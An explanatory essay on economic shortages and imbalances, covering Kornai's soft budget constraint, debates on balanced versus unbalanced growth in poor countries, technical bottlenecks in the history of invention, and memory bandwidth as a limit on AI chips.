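Differences in accounting and in the mix of industries could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. But the ratio is a poor guide to differences among the socialist countries. Hungary has the highest figure, yet its shops were better stocked than Poland's or the Soviet Union's. One possible reason is that the 1968 reforms gave Hungarian firms more freedom to buy their own inputs, and so to hoard them.

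Unfinished construction is a sign of investment hunger. In the Soviet Union, its value rose from about 73% of a year's investment in 1970 to about 87% in 1980, despite repeated campaigns to concentrate on fewer projects.

Consumers waited too. East Germans who ordered a Trabant car in the 1980s usually waited more than ten years. Because a place in the queue was valuable, people joined long before they needed a car, often as soon as they turned 18, so the wait overstates how long they went without a car they needed.

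### Were soft budgets the cause?

Gomulka (1985), in *Kornai's Soft Budget Constraint and the Shortage Phenomenon*, argued that Kornai had given budgets too much weight and prices too little. If prices can move, firms that spend freely bid them up, which produces inflation instead of shortages. Yugoslavia had soft budgets and freer prices than its neighbours, and it suffered more from inflation than from shortages.

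Kornai replied in *Gomulka on the Soft Budget Constraint* (1985). In his theory, a higher price does not reduce demand if the state then gives the buyer more money. Prices and subsidies can keep rising together without ending the shortage. The disagreement therefore depends on how fully and how quickly the state compensates firms. If it covers only half of a price rise, a large enough increase can still end the shortage.

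Poland provided something close to a test when its government freed most prices on 1 January 1990. Prices rose by almost 80% that month, and goods returned to the shops within weeks. This seems to support Gomulka, since most firms still belonged to the state, but the government had also cut subsidies and made credit expensive, so firms' budgets became harder at the same time. Poland's experience therefore shows that free prices and tighter money together can end queues quickly without mass privatisation, but not which of the two did more.

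Károly Attila Soós, in *Acta Oeconomica* 33 (1984), put more emphasis on the rigid structure of supply, since factories were slow to switch to the products buyers wanted. This helps explain why some goods were scarce while others sat unsold. But rigidity alone does not explain why scarcity was so much more common than surplus. Explaining that also requires a source of high demand.

Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the soft budget constraint for the shortage phenomenon*, traced shortages to the planners, who wanted fast growth and were better at starting investment than at increasing production. Workers also earned wages from this investment and tried to spend them on consumer goods that did not yet exist. In Bajt's view, this would create shortages whether firms' budgets were hard or soft. He also pointed out that every firm is both a buyer and a seller, so a theory cannot assume that firms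 face different price rules when buying than when selling.

Bajt's explanation resembles the one Kornai gave in 1972. Kornai later said he had censored himself in *Economics of Shortage* so that a Hungarian publisher could print it. The book never uses the word "party", and many Western readers concluded that he saw soft budgets as the root of the problem. In *The Socialist System* he set out the chain of causes in five blocks. The Communist Party's undivided power and its ideology came first, soft budgets fourth, and shortage and forced growth last, which made soft budgets the mechanism through which deeper causes worked.

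Some economists doubt that even this is the root cause. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* argues that the basic problem was a lack of knowledge, because planners without markets cannot find out what inputs are worth. This explains waste well, but it explains general shortage less well, because planners who merely lacked knowledge should have made too much of many goods as well as too little of others.

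### Was there a general shortage at all?

Richard Portes and David Winter challenged the facts. In 1980 they published estimates for consumer goods in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland, using the rule that

quantity sold = min(demand, supply)

In any year the statistics show only the smaller of demand and supply. Portes and Winter assumed that demand depended on factors such as household income and savings, and supply on factors such as the economy's output and the plan. This allowed them to estimate which was smaller each year. They found no persistent excess demand for consumer goods as a whole. Household savings supported this finding, since people who cannot find anything to buy should build up cash, and savings rates were not unusually high. In a later defence of this approach, Portes objected to the conventional picture of planned economies as perpetual "shortage economies".

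Kornai objected mainly to adding all goods together. Suppose people want 100 cars and 100 motorcycles, and the shops have 80 cars and 120 motorcycles. If both cost the same, total supply equals total demand. Twenty people who wanted a car may then buy a motorcycle instead. This forced substitution leaves no unspent money, so the statistics show a market in balance despite the shortage of cars.

The two sides were also largely studying different buyers. Portes and Winter measured what households bought, and Kornai agreed that households had hard budgets. In his theory, the insatiable buyers were firms. Governments may therefore have usually matched total wages to the goods in the shops, while particular goods were scarce and factories competed for steel. The estimates are evidence against a looser version of the theory, in which people always had more money than they could spend.

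### Why states and banks rescue bad projects

Kornai originally attributed rescues to paternalism, with the state caring for its firms as a parent does for children. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that even a lender who cares only about money may be unable to refuse a rescue.

Suppose a state bank lends 100 each to projects it cannot tell apart. A good project repays 130 after a year. A bad one repays nothing after a year, but will repay 150 after two if the bank lends another 100. The bank would never knowingly start a bad project, which costs 200 and returns 150. But once the first 100 is spent, the bank lends again, because it would lose 100 by refusing and loses only 50 by continuing.

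Managers can foresee that the bank will lend a second time. They enjoy running any project that gets completed, so they apply for loans even when their project is bad. If the bank could bind itself never to lend twice, managers with bad projects would not apply. But they don't believe its threat to cut them off, because when the time comes, carrying it out would lose the bank money.

Dewatripont and Maskin argued that several small banks can make the threat believable. If the first bank has no money left, a second must provide the other 100 and will want a share of the proceeds. The first bank then has less reason to supervise the project carefully, so the expected repayment may fall from 150 to 90. The second bank will not lend 100 to get back 90, so managers with bad projects do not apply. But small banks may also refuse slow projects that are worth completing.

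This explains why a promise to be strict is often not enough to harden a budget, but it leaves out much of what interested Kornai, including how soft budgets affect prices, hoarding and managers' attention. Kornai complained in 2012 that economists had modelled the broken promise because it was easy to express in mathematics, and that they still lacked broad statistics on how common soft budgets were under capitalism.

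### Capitalism as a surplus economy

In an earlier book, *Anti-Equilibrium* (1971), Kornai argued that planned economies have constant excess demand and capitalist ones constant excess supply, according to the economist Gérard Roland (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*, 2021). Kornai later called capitalism a surplus economy, which Apricitas' *Capitalism and the Surplus Economy* summarises as one with surplus inventories, capacity and workers. American industry, for example, has used about 80% of its capacity on average since the 1970s.

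Kornai regarded surplus as normal under capitalism, just as shortage was normal under socialism. Spare capacity lets firms serve new customers quickly, and sellers who fear losing customers have a reason to improve their products. The drawbacks include unsold goods and unemployment.

Kornai also saw "islands" of shortage inside capitalist economies. His main example was Hungarian health care, where patients faced waiting lists, could not choose their doctor and gave staff "gratitude money". He concluded that shortage necessarily appears where the state owns a service and provides it free. This is too strong, because England cut its waits sharply while care remained free and public hospitals provided most of it. The maximum wait for hospital treatment there was 18 months in 2000. By the end of 2008, after large increases in spending and strict targets, about 90% of patients who needed admission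 began treatment within 18 weeks of a doctor's referral. Waits grew long again in the following decade, which suggests that preventing shortage in such a service takes constant effort.

### The supply squeeze of 2021

Hoarding also occurs where firms have to cover their own losses. In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for computer chips. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had already promised their capacity to makers of phones, computers and other electronics. A modern car needs a thousand chips or more, and the lack of a single one-dollar chip can prevent its sale. Carmakers parked thousands of almost finished vehicles while they waited for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce the industry's 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles.

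Buyers responded much as Kornai's managers had. Many ordered more chips than they needed or placed the same order with several suppliers. Mark Liu, chairman of the largest contract chipmaker, TSMC, said more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, so someone was accumulating them. But the US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

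Rising prices did not end the chip shortage immediately, because new factories take years to build. In *Shortageflation 3.0*, Kolodko (2021) compared the pandemic economy with planned economies that had both shortages and inflation. In both cases, households had built up savings because they could not spend as they wished.

These events support Kornai's account of how uncertain supply leads to hoarding, but they also show that hoarding can start without soft budgets. It ended sooner, however, than in the socialist economies Kornai described. By late 2022, makers of phones and computers had more chips than they could use, and holding them was expensive, so they cut their orders. The memory-chip maker Micron reduced its production by about 20%.

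## Balanced and unbalanced growth in poor countries

János Kornai criticised governments that rushed ahead with heavy industry while housing and services fell behind. Economists who advised poor countries had been arguing about a similar choice since the 1940s. Some wanted many industries to grow together, so that each would have customers and suppliers. Others thought a poor country should start with a few projects and use the resulting shortages to decide what to build next.

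### The shoe factory

The case for balance began with a 1943 article by Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who was studying how eastern and south-eastern Europe could industrialise after the war. Farms there had many more workers than they needed. A shoe factory could hire 20,000 of them, but they would spend only a small part of their wages on shoes. Their neighbours would be no richer, so most of the shoes would go unsold. Rosenstein-Rodan proposed moving a million workers into a whole range of industries that make the things workers buy (quoted in Alacevich, 2011, *Early Development Economics Debates Revisited*). Each industry's workers would then be customers for the others. Economists call such a coordinated programme a "big push".

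The argument also applied to roads and power stations. In the early nineteenth century, Indian wages were less than half of English ones, yet investors built textile mills in Lancashire and not in Bombay. Rosenstein-Rodan explained that a mill in Bombay would also have needed a bridge, a road or a railway line, which would have cost more than the mill saved on wages. A bridge might pay for itself if it served fifty factories, but it could not be built at a fiftieth of the size to serve only one.

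The economist Ragnar Nurkse developed the argument for balanced growth in 1953. He wanted each industry to grow in line with demand for its products, not every industry to grow at the same rate. If incomes rise by 10% and people then buy 5% more food and 15% more furniture, food production should rise by 5% and furniture production by 15%.

### When firms can industrialise only together

Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned the shoe factory into a mathematical model in 1989. Suppose an economy makes many goods, people spend the same amount on each, and each industry has 100 workers. A craftsman makes one unit of a good, sells it for 1 and earns 1. A factory needs 25 workers however much it produces, and each additional worker makes two units. It has to pay each worker 1.4, because people dislike factory work, and it cannot charge more than 1 without losing its customers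 to craftsmen.

| | One factory alone | A factory in every industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 150 |
| Workers | 75 | 100 |
| Wages paid | 105 | 140 |
| Profit | −5 | 10 |

A factory built alone can sell only 100 units, because everyone else is still poor, and it loses 5. If every industry builds one, total wages and profits rise to 150 per industry, so people can buy the extra goods and each factory earns 10. Without coordination, the economy can stay poor even though everyone would gain by industrialising together.

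Let L be the number of workers in each industry, α the output of a production worker, w the factory wage and F the number of workers needed just to run the factory. Factories are then profitable together but not alone when

L(1/w − 1/α) < F < L(1 − w/α)

In the example, the trap exists only if F lies between 21.4 and 30. The upper limit is always w times the lower one, so the trap disappears if factories pay no more than crafts do. This is because a factory can help other firms only by raising people's incomes. The lone factory loses 5, but its workers earn 30 more than they did as craftsmen, so total income rises by 25, and most of this goes to other industries. If the factory paid the craft wage and still lost money, total income would fall and the next factory would have even fewer buyers.

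The model also assumes that firms sell only at home. A shoe factory that exports can grow without incomes at home rising, and many countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, began to industrialise by exporting. Rosenstein-Rodan accepted that trade reduced the size of the push required but thought a push was still necessary. His case was stronger for infrastructure than for consumer goods, because roads, unlike shoes, cannot be traded between countries.

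### Hirschman's scarce resource

Albert Hirschman went to Colombia in 1952 as an economic adviser and stayed for four years. In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), he argued that poor countries usually have savings, workers and skills that nobody is using well, and that the scarce resource is the ability to make and carry out investment decisions. Gualerzi and Cibils (2015), in *Development Economics today*, show how this led him to reject the big push, because planning dozens of industries at once takes so much of this ability that a country with enough of it would not be poor.

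Hirschman recommended a chain of disequilibria, in which each investment creates a shortage or a surplus that makes the next decision easier. For example:

1. A brewery opens and imports its bottles.
2. Bottle imports grow to 30 million a year. A local bottle works could cover its costs by selling 25 million, so an investor builds one.
3. The bottle works overloads the local power supply. Factory owners and residents complain until the government builds a power station.
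4. The new power station has capacity to spare, and the bottle works sells cheap jars, so someone opens a jam factory.

The brewery's demand for bottles is a backward linkage because it encourages a supplier to invest, and the supply of cheap jars is a forward linkage because it encourages a user to invest. Hirschman called the later projects induced investment. He measured a linkage by multiplying the output of the industry it might create by the probability that someone would create that industry.

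In Hirschman's account, a town like this reaches balance through a series of uneven advances, as one industry moves ahead and the others catch up. Someone who compared the town only before and after would see more beer, bottles, power and jam, and might conclude that everything had grown together.

Paul Streeten, an Austrian-born British economist, reached similar conclusions in an article that he wrote independently of Hirschman's book and published in 1959, after a delay caused by a printers' strike. Like Hirschman, he thought that imbalance saves scarce decision-making ability by showing where action is most urgent. He also worried that if every industry had to grow in proportion to the rest, firms would be held to the slow and uncertain pace of the whole economy and could never build ahead of demand.

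### Infrastructure first or factories first

The two camps disagreed about what to build first. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted the state to start with infrastructure, because it normally makes up 30 to 35% of all investment and private firms would not build it in time. Hirschman agreed that a country needs a minimum of roads and power before it can have any factories, but beyond that he preferred to build factories first. He argued that spare infrastructure only encourages investment, while a factory without enough power puts pressure on the government to supply more.

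Southern Italy tried infrastructure first. In 1950 the Italian government set up a development fund for the region, which at first spent mainly on irrigation, aqueducts and roads. Few factories followed, and in 1957 a new law added large subsidies for industry. In Brazil, factories came first, and industry around São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro outgrew the power supply. By the early 1950s electricity was rationed. In 1957 the federal government founded a company, Furnas, to build a large hydroelectric plant, which began delivering power in 1963.

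Both examples fit Hirschman's argument, but in the Brazilian one, factories faced shortages for about a decade before the pressure produced a power station.

### When a shortage brings relief

Hirschman's strategy depends on someone responding to each shortage. In *The Strategy of Economic Development*, he admitted that this does not always happen. But he thought a country that could not respond to a visible shortage was even less likely to succeed at planning many industries in advance.

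A response is more likely when failure is obvious and people cannot tolerate it. Hirschman noticed that airlines in Colombia worked much better than roads. A badly maintained aeroplane may crash, while a badly maintained road gets slower. *A Dissenter's Confession*, his 1984 account of how he came to write the book, applies the same idea to road surfaces. A highway engineer had told him that cheap asphalt was better than gravel for quiet roads, because neglected asphalt develops deep holes that lead drivers to demand repairs, whereas gravel deteriorates with less protest.

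People also press less for relief if they have another option. In Nigeria in the 1960s, Hirschman found that the railways performed badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer complained, and the state covered the railways' losses. A factory that buys its own generator may likewise lose interest in the public power supply.

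Even when someone responds to a shortage, the response may take too long. If the supply of the scarce good grows slowly, buyers pay more for years, other prices and wages rise too, and the country gets inflation. Imports can fill the gap only if the country has enough foreign currency to pay for them. Shortages are therefore most useful when they are easy to see, someone who can relieve them gains by doing so, and relief takes months or a few years. A lack of schooling does not meet any of these conditions very well, partly because production does not stop when children leave school too early, so the shortage is hard to see.

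Hirschman acknowledged that governments could take imbalance too far and that nobody could say in advance how much was best. He also saw that the strategy might stop working once people expected it. A ministry that knows officials are creating a shortage to make it act can wait for them to give in.

### Currie's objection and the Colombian steel mill

Hirschman's main opponent in Colombia was Lauchlin Currie, a Canadian-born economist who had advised President Roosevelt and led the World Bank's first mission there in 1949. Sandilands's *Albert Hirschman, Lauchlin Currie, 'linkages' theory, and Paul Rosenstein Rodan's 'Big Push'* includes a chapter that Currie wrote in 1970 but never published. Currie considered the debate over balanced and unbalanced growth a mistake. He argued that no prominent economist had ever proposed that all industries expand in perfect step, and that no country could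 do it anyway.

Currie also thought Hirschman contradicted himself. If a poor country lacks the skills to run many projects at once, it will also lack the skills to build everything that the linkages require. In his experience, such countries had plenty of people ready to propose grand projects but lacked good projects and sufficient reason to invest in them. He mocked Hirschman's strategy as "lurching development", like a drunk who moves forward by swaying from side to side. In his view, a government should estimate the demand for power and build the station it needs, rather than deliberately build one that is too large or too small.

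Hirschman had a reasonable answer to the charge of contradiction. Building a bottle works next to a brewery that already buys 30 million bottles takes less foresight than building both at once, along with a dozen other factories. His answer to Currie's warning about losses was weaker. If the first investors lose money because power or customers fail to appear, others may decide not to invest.

The two men disagreed most concretely about a steel mill at Paz del Río, in the Colombian interior. Currie's mission opposed it because the raw materials were mediocre, the site lacked cooling water and transport was expensive. The mission recommended a small plant on the Caribbean coast that would melt imported scrap. A government committee that Currie advised then suggested, as a compromise, a smaller and simpler mill in the interior that could expand as its workers gained experience. The company's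 board insisted on the original design, which would make 140,000 tons a year and was expected to cost $70–80 million. By 1959 the mill had cost almost $200 million.

The committee had calculated that the money for the project could instead build schools for 900,000 children, or power plants equal to half of Colombia's existing supply. Hirschman defended the mill because of its linkages. When he used input-output tables to rank industries by how much they bought from and sold to other industries, iron and steel came first.

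Alacevich argues that the two camps were much closer in practice than in their books. Currie's mission had complained that the site was too isolated to attract other heavy industry, which is an argument about linkages. The committee's plan to start small and learn followed the kind of sequence Hirschman favoured, and both men wanted more attention to schools, farming and small industry. This describes their reasoning convincingly, but they still gave opposite advice about an expensive project.

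Currie was probably right about the mill. Sandilands notes that the government protected the mill by banning imports of cheaper and better steel from Venezuela, so Colombian firms that used steel paid for the mill's problems for decades. An industry can have many linkages and still hold back its customers if its product is expensive. Hirschman based his ranking on past sales and left out the price of steel and how much of it Colombians would buy.

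### Do linkages predict growth?

Early statistical tests gave linkages little support. In 1970 Pan Yotopoulos and Lawrence Lau compared countries and found that those whose sectors grew more unevenly tended to grow more slowly. Three years later, Yotopoulos and Jeffrey Nugent found little evidence that linkages helped explain which industries grew fastest in poor countries, but more support for a version of the theory in which industries grow in balance.

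These tests were weak, partly because they could not tell a planned balance from one that appears after a series of shortages. Input-output tables also show only who buys from whom, not whether those purchases led to new investment. A brewery that imports its bottles may spend as much on them as one whose demand led an investor to build a bottle works. Economists argued for much of the 1970s about how to measure linkages, and Hirschman conceded that linkages had been much harder to use for planning than for explaining economic history.

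Ernest Liu gave a different reason for supporting industries that supply others in *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* (2019). Suppose steel mills sell to machine builders, who sell to carmakers. Because banks lend too little, machine builders and carmakers buy too few inputs, and an extra dollar of inputs would add $1.10 to the output of either. An extra dollar's worth of steel would then add $1.10 worth of machines, and so $1.21 worth of cars, compared with $1.10 for an extra dollar's worth of machines. The effects of poor lending accumulate along the chain, so the shortfall is greatest in steel, even if the steel mills have no trouble borrowing.

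Liu found that South Korea's government in the 1970s, and China's more recently, favoured industries where his measure of this shortfall was high. This suggests that their policies may have raised output, but does not prove it. Nor does it support Hirschman's ranking itself, because under Liu's theory an industry with many linkages deserves no subsidy if its customers can already buy all they want at a price that reflects its cost.

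From 1973 to 1979 the Korean government gave cheap loans and other help to steel, chemicals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and non-ferrous metals. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Nathan Lane compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the programme. He estimated that the policy raised their output by about 80% relative to the others, and the lead lasted after most of the support had ended. Industries that bought a lot from the favoured ones also grew faster, which is evidence for forward linkages. The evidence for benefits to suppliers was weaker.

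The 80% is a difference between industries, so it may overstate the gain to the country. Some of the cheap credit probably came at the expense of textiles and other industries that received no help. Still, the benefits to customers are hard to explain if the programme only moved money from some industries to others.

The World Bank had doubted Korea's plans for a steel mill, as it had doubted Colombia's. Korea built its mill on the coast at Pohang, where ships could deliver ore and coal. The first stage could make about a million tons a year, seven times as much as Colombia's mill at Paz del Río, and the mill was soon selling steel at competitive prices. Steel had similar linkages in both countries, so the difference in results probably had more to do with costs, scale and management than with linkages.

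### Growth diagnostics

A government that can manage only a few reforms still has to decide where to begin. Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed a method in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005). They assumed that low private investment is the main symptom and looked for the constraint whose removal would raise it most. Their decision tree asks a series of questions:

1. Is investment low because finance is expensive or because projects earn too little?
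2. If finance is expensive, does the country lack savings and access to foreign loans, or do its banks do a poor job of lending the money it has?
3. If projects earn too little, are they unproductive because of poor infrastructure, skills or geography, or do investors keep too little of what the projects produce?
4. If investors keep too little, is the cause government, through taxes, corruption or instability, or is it the market?

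The last branch includes the shoe factory that fails because no one builds the other factories, and the firm that discovers a profitable new export but loses most of the profit to imitators.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco compared Brazil with El Salvador. Brazilian firms paid some of the highest interest rates in the world and still wanted to borrow, and investment rose when foreign money was easier to get. The constraint was therefore finance, mainly because the country saved too little. In El Salvador, interest rates were low and banks had money to lend, but firms did not want to borrow it. The government had already made many of the reforms that economists usually recommend. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco concluded that El Salvador lacked profitable new lines of business to replace coffee, cotton and sugar. More savings would therefore have done little for El Salvador, although they would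 have helped Brazil.

Economists who use the method can't observe most of a country's shadow prices directly, so they look for other signs. If electricity is the constraint, firms will buy generators, and businesses that need little power will do better than those that need a lot. Investment should also rise when the power supply improves. A high price alone doesn't show that an input is the constraint, because an input can be expensive in a country where more of it would add little to investment.

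The method works less well when several constraints bind at once. Suppose a project returns 20% a year, corrupt officials take half of that, and a loan costs 15%. The investor keeps 10% and loses 5% a year after paying interest. If the government halves the bribes, the investor keeps 15% and only breaks even. Cutting the interest rate to 10% instead has the same result. Together, the two reforms leave a profit of 5%, but an economist who looked at how investors responded to either one alone might conclude that it hardly mattered. Checking reforms in pairs would avoid this mistake, but ten possible constraints make 45 pairs, and few countries have had enough reforms to provide evidence on more than a handful of them.

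## How technical imbalances direct invention

Economists have to infer a country's main constraint from indirect signs, but the people at the machines in a workshop can often see what is holding up production. Nathan Rosenberg, an American economic historian, thought this explained much of what they invented. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) begins by arguing that the desire for profit cannot explain why inventors worked on a particular machine in a particular decade, because a dollar saved on labour is worth the same as a dollar saved on coal.

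Rosenberg argued that when one part of a process improves, the parts that work with it often cannot keep up, and firms lose much of the benefit until those parts improve too. This technical imbalance gives engineers a specific problem to solve, and solving it may create another imbalance elsewhere. Rosenberg called a chain of such problems and solutions a "compulsive sequence".

In the early 1890s, makers of bicycle wheels began to use a forming tool that shaped the outside of a hub faster than ordinary drills could bore the inside. To speed up the boring, they adopted a drill that gunmakers already used, which had a channel that carried oil to its cutting edge. The imbalance therefore led them to borrow an invention rather than make a new one.

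Rosenberg described several "focusing devices", including imbalances and strikes. In 1825, Manchester cotton manufacturers whose spinners were on strike asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented a spinning machine that needed far less skill to run.

### Spinning and weaving

The best-known example comes from the English cotton industry. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send thread across the loom by pulling a cord and roughly doubled a weaver's output. Each weaver already needed yarn from several spinners, so the shortage of yarn grew worse as cotton weavers took up the shuttle in the 1750s and 1760s. In 1761 the Society of Arts in London offered a prize for a machine that would let one person spin six threads at once. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny a few years later, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Samuel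 Crompton completed the spinning mule in 1779.

Harold Catling, a historian of the mule, estimated how many hours of work it took to spin 100 pounds of cotton.

| Method | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Hand spinning in India, 18th century | more than 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule, about 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |
| Roberts's self-acting mule, about 1825 | 135 |

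Once yarn became plentiful, weaving became the bottleneck. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, recalled a conversation in 1784 with some men from Manchester who expected mills to spin more cotton than anyone could weave once Arkwright's patent ran out. He patented a power loom the next year, but it worked badly, partly because the operator had to keep stopping it to coat the threads with paste. Other inventors did not solve that problem until about 1803. Meanwhile, employers hired more hand weavers, whose number reached about 240,000 in the 1820s. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833. The imbalance drew Cartwright's attention almost at once, but machines took more than thirty years to relieve it.

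The prize of 1761 is good evidence that people saw the yarn shortage before anyone had solved it. Cartwright's story is weaker evidence because he told it many years later. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt's 1738 patent for a roller-spinning machine is awkward for the theory, because few cotton weavers used Kay's shuttle at the time. Spinning took more labour than any other stage of production, so it would probably have attracted inventors even without the shuttle.

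### Cutting steel and machine tools

Rosenberg's main example is high-speed steel, an alloy that stays hard when very hot. The engineer Frederick Taylor and his colleagues showed it at the Paris Exposition of 1900. Their lathe took heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous limit of 18 to 22.

Existing lathes could not use the cutting speed that the new steel allowed. The power needed for a cut is the cutting force multiplied by the speed, so if the force stays the same, going from 20 to 90 feet a minute takes 4.5 times as much power. The old belts and gears could not deliver it, and the old frames could not take the strain. Within about ten years manufacturers had redesigned nearly the whole machine, with heavier beds, wider belts and stronger feed mechanisms. They also went further than the new steel required, replacing a crude system of pulleys with gearboxes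 that changed speed with a lever. This made the machines useful for more kinds of work.

Sometimes the cutter limited what the machine could do. A. L. De Leeuw, an engineer at the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, found that milling cutters failed well before the machine reached full power. The company then designed a cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

Rosenberg thought imbalances led to fewer inventions in farming, because a farmer who noticed a problem seldom had the training to solve it. Hirschman's theory of induced investment has a similar weakness, since it relies on someone being able to respond to a shortage.

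### Reverse salients and the limits of direct current

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, studied whole systems, such as an electricity network with its power stations, wires, managers and regulators. He used the term "reverse salient" for a component that holds back a growing technical system. In military history, the term means a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest.

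Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and added electric motors, and both the iron and the motors disturbed magnetic compasses. Guns also gained range, so a small error in direction mattered more. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and several other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism.

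Before engineers can do much about a complaint, such as that the compass is unreliable or that electricity costs too much to deliver, they have to turn it into specific problems they can try to solve. Hughes called these critical problems. His main case, in *Networks of Power* (1983), was electric lighting.

Thomas Edison's first station in New York opened in 1882 and supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which suited his lamps. Suppose the station sends power P at voltage V to customers at distance L, through two wires of cross-section A, made of copper with resistivity r. The current is P/V and the resistance of the wires is 2rL/A, so the wires waste

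(P/V)² × 2rL/A

If the company accepts the loss of a fraction f of the power, it can solve for A and multiply by the length of the wires to find the volume of copper it needs:

copper = 4rL²P/(fV²)

Serving customers twice as far away takes four times as much copper, and doubling the voltage cuts the copper by three quarters. At 110 volts, Edison could serve customers economically only within about a mile of the station.

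The critical problem was to raise the voltage without changing the lamps. Edison solved this by having two 110-volt circuits share a middle wire, with 220 volts between the outer two. Each wire then needed only a quarter of the cross-section, so the three wires together used 3/8 as much copper as the original two. With the original amount of copper, a station could reach about 1.6 times as far.

This was a large saving, but it was not enough to bring electricity to a city from a distant waterfall. That required thousands of volts. Even at 1,000 volts, the wires need only about 1/83 of the copper they need at 110, but nobody had a cheap way to bring direct current back down to a safe voltage for lamps. Transformers could do this for alternating current. William Stanley demonstrated an alternating-current system with transformers in Massachusetts in 1886, and his employer, George Westinghouse,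 began selling it that year. Alternating current then had a reverse salient of its own, the lack of a good motor, until Nikola Tesla patented one in 1888.

Rosenberg's theory explains why so many engineers in the 1880s worked on transmission, but not why Edison's company could solve only part of the problem. Hughes argued that some lags can be cured by what he called conservative inventions, which improve the existing system, while others need radical inventions, which start a rival system. The three-wire circuit was conservative, whereas the transformer was radical because a company that used it had to give up direct current, at least for transmission. Rosenberg noticed a similar outcome in the contest between armour and firearms. By 1588 a French duke's suit of armour weighed over 100 pounds, and in the next century infantry mostly gave up armour. But he mentioned this only in a footnote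 and did not try to explain when such outcomes occur.

Some lags have causes outside engineering. In the early twentieth century, greater London had 65 electricity companies and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had one large, cheap system. Hughes found that British engineers and equipment were as good as anyone's. The obstacle was a series of laws that confined electricity supply to local government boundaries, so the solution had to come from Parliament.

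### Uneven innovation and the American slowdown

If an industry needs improvements from all its suppliers at once, its progress depends on how evenly those improvements are spread. Suppose a car's performance depends on its software and its battery in fixed proportions. If both improve by 2% a year, the car improves by 2%. If software improves by 4% and the battery not at all, the average is still 2% but the car gets no better.

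Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, proposed that technical imbalances between industries partly explain why American productivity has grown slowly since the 1970s despite rapid progress in computing and electronics. They studied total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the inputs used. Their data cover 462 manufacturing industries from 1958 to 2011 and 42 other industries from 1987 (Chicago Booth Review, *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, 2023). For each industry, they used input-output tables to identify its suppliers and patent citations to identify the industries whose ideas it drew on. They then measured how much productivity growth and patenting varied among those industries.

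An industry's productivity and innovation grew more slowly when its suppliers' progress was more uneven. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, productivity in American manufacturing would have grown twice as fast from 1997 to 2007 if the variance of TFP growth had stayed at its 1977–87 level. They also calculated that cutting productivity growth by 20% in the ten fastest-growing industries and raising it in the slower half would have added 0.6 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth over the same decade.

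The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is harder to believe. Doubling the growth rate would bring it close to the rates of the previous two decades, which would leave almost none of the slowdown for other causes to explain. Computers and semiconductors had by far the fastest measured growth in these years, so a few unusual industries probably account for much of the rise in variance. Anything else that slowed growth in the industries that buy from them could look like an effect of imbalance.

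*Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (2023), one of two comments the journal published with the paper, cites Atalay's evidence that firms can hardly replace one material with another. In that case, uneven progress would reduce total output even without affecting what anyone invents. The distinction matters for policy because only the effect on invention is a reason to expect that helping lagging industries would also speed up research elsewhere.

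### Memory as a limit on AI hardware

An AI chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. For decades, designers improved arithmetic speed much more than memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor. Amir Gholami and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the peak arithmetic speed of server chips had risen about 60,000-fold over twenty years, while memory bandwidth had risen about 100-fold.

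The gap between memory speed and arithmetic speed matters most when a language model writes text, because the chip must read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each word or part of a word. For a model with 35 billion parameters of two bytes each, Nvidia's H100 chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes and about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If the chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators can serve hundreds of users with each reading, but the chip must also store and read a record of every user's conversation, so memory becomes the constraint again.

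The next table shows arithmetic speed, in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and bandwidth for five generations of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 0.73 | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.6 | 201 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |

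From 2016 to 2022, arithmetic speed rose 47-fold and bandwidth less than fivefold, but on the B200, bandwidth kept pace. All five chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013, originally for graphics, and later versions became much faster as demand from AI grew.

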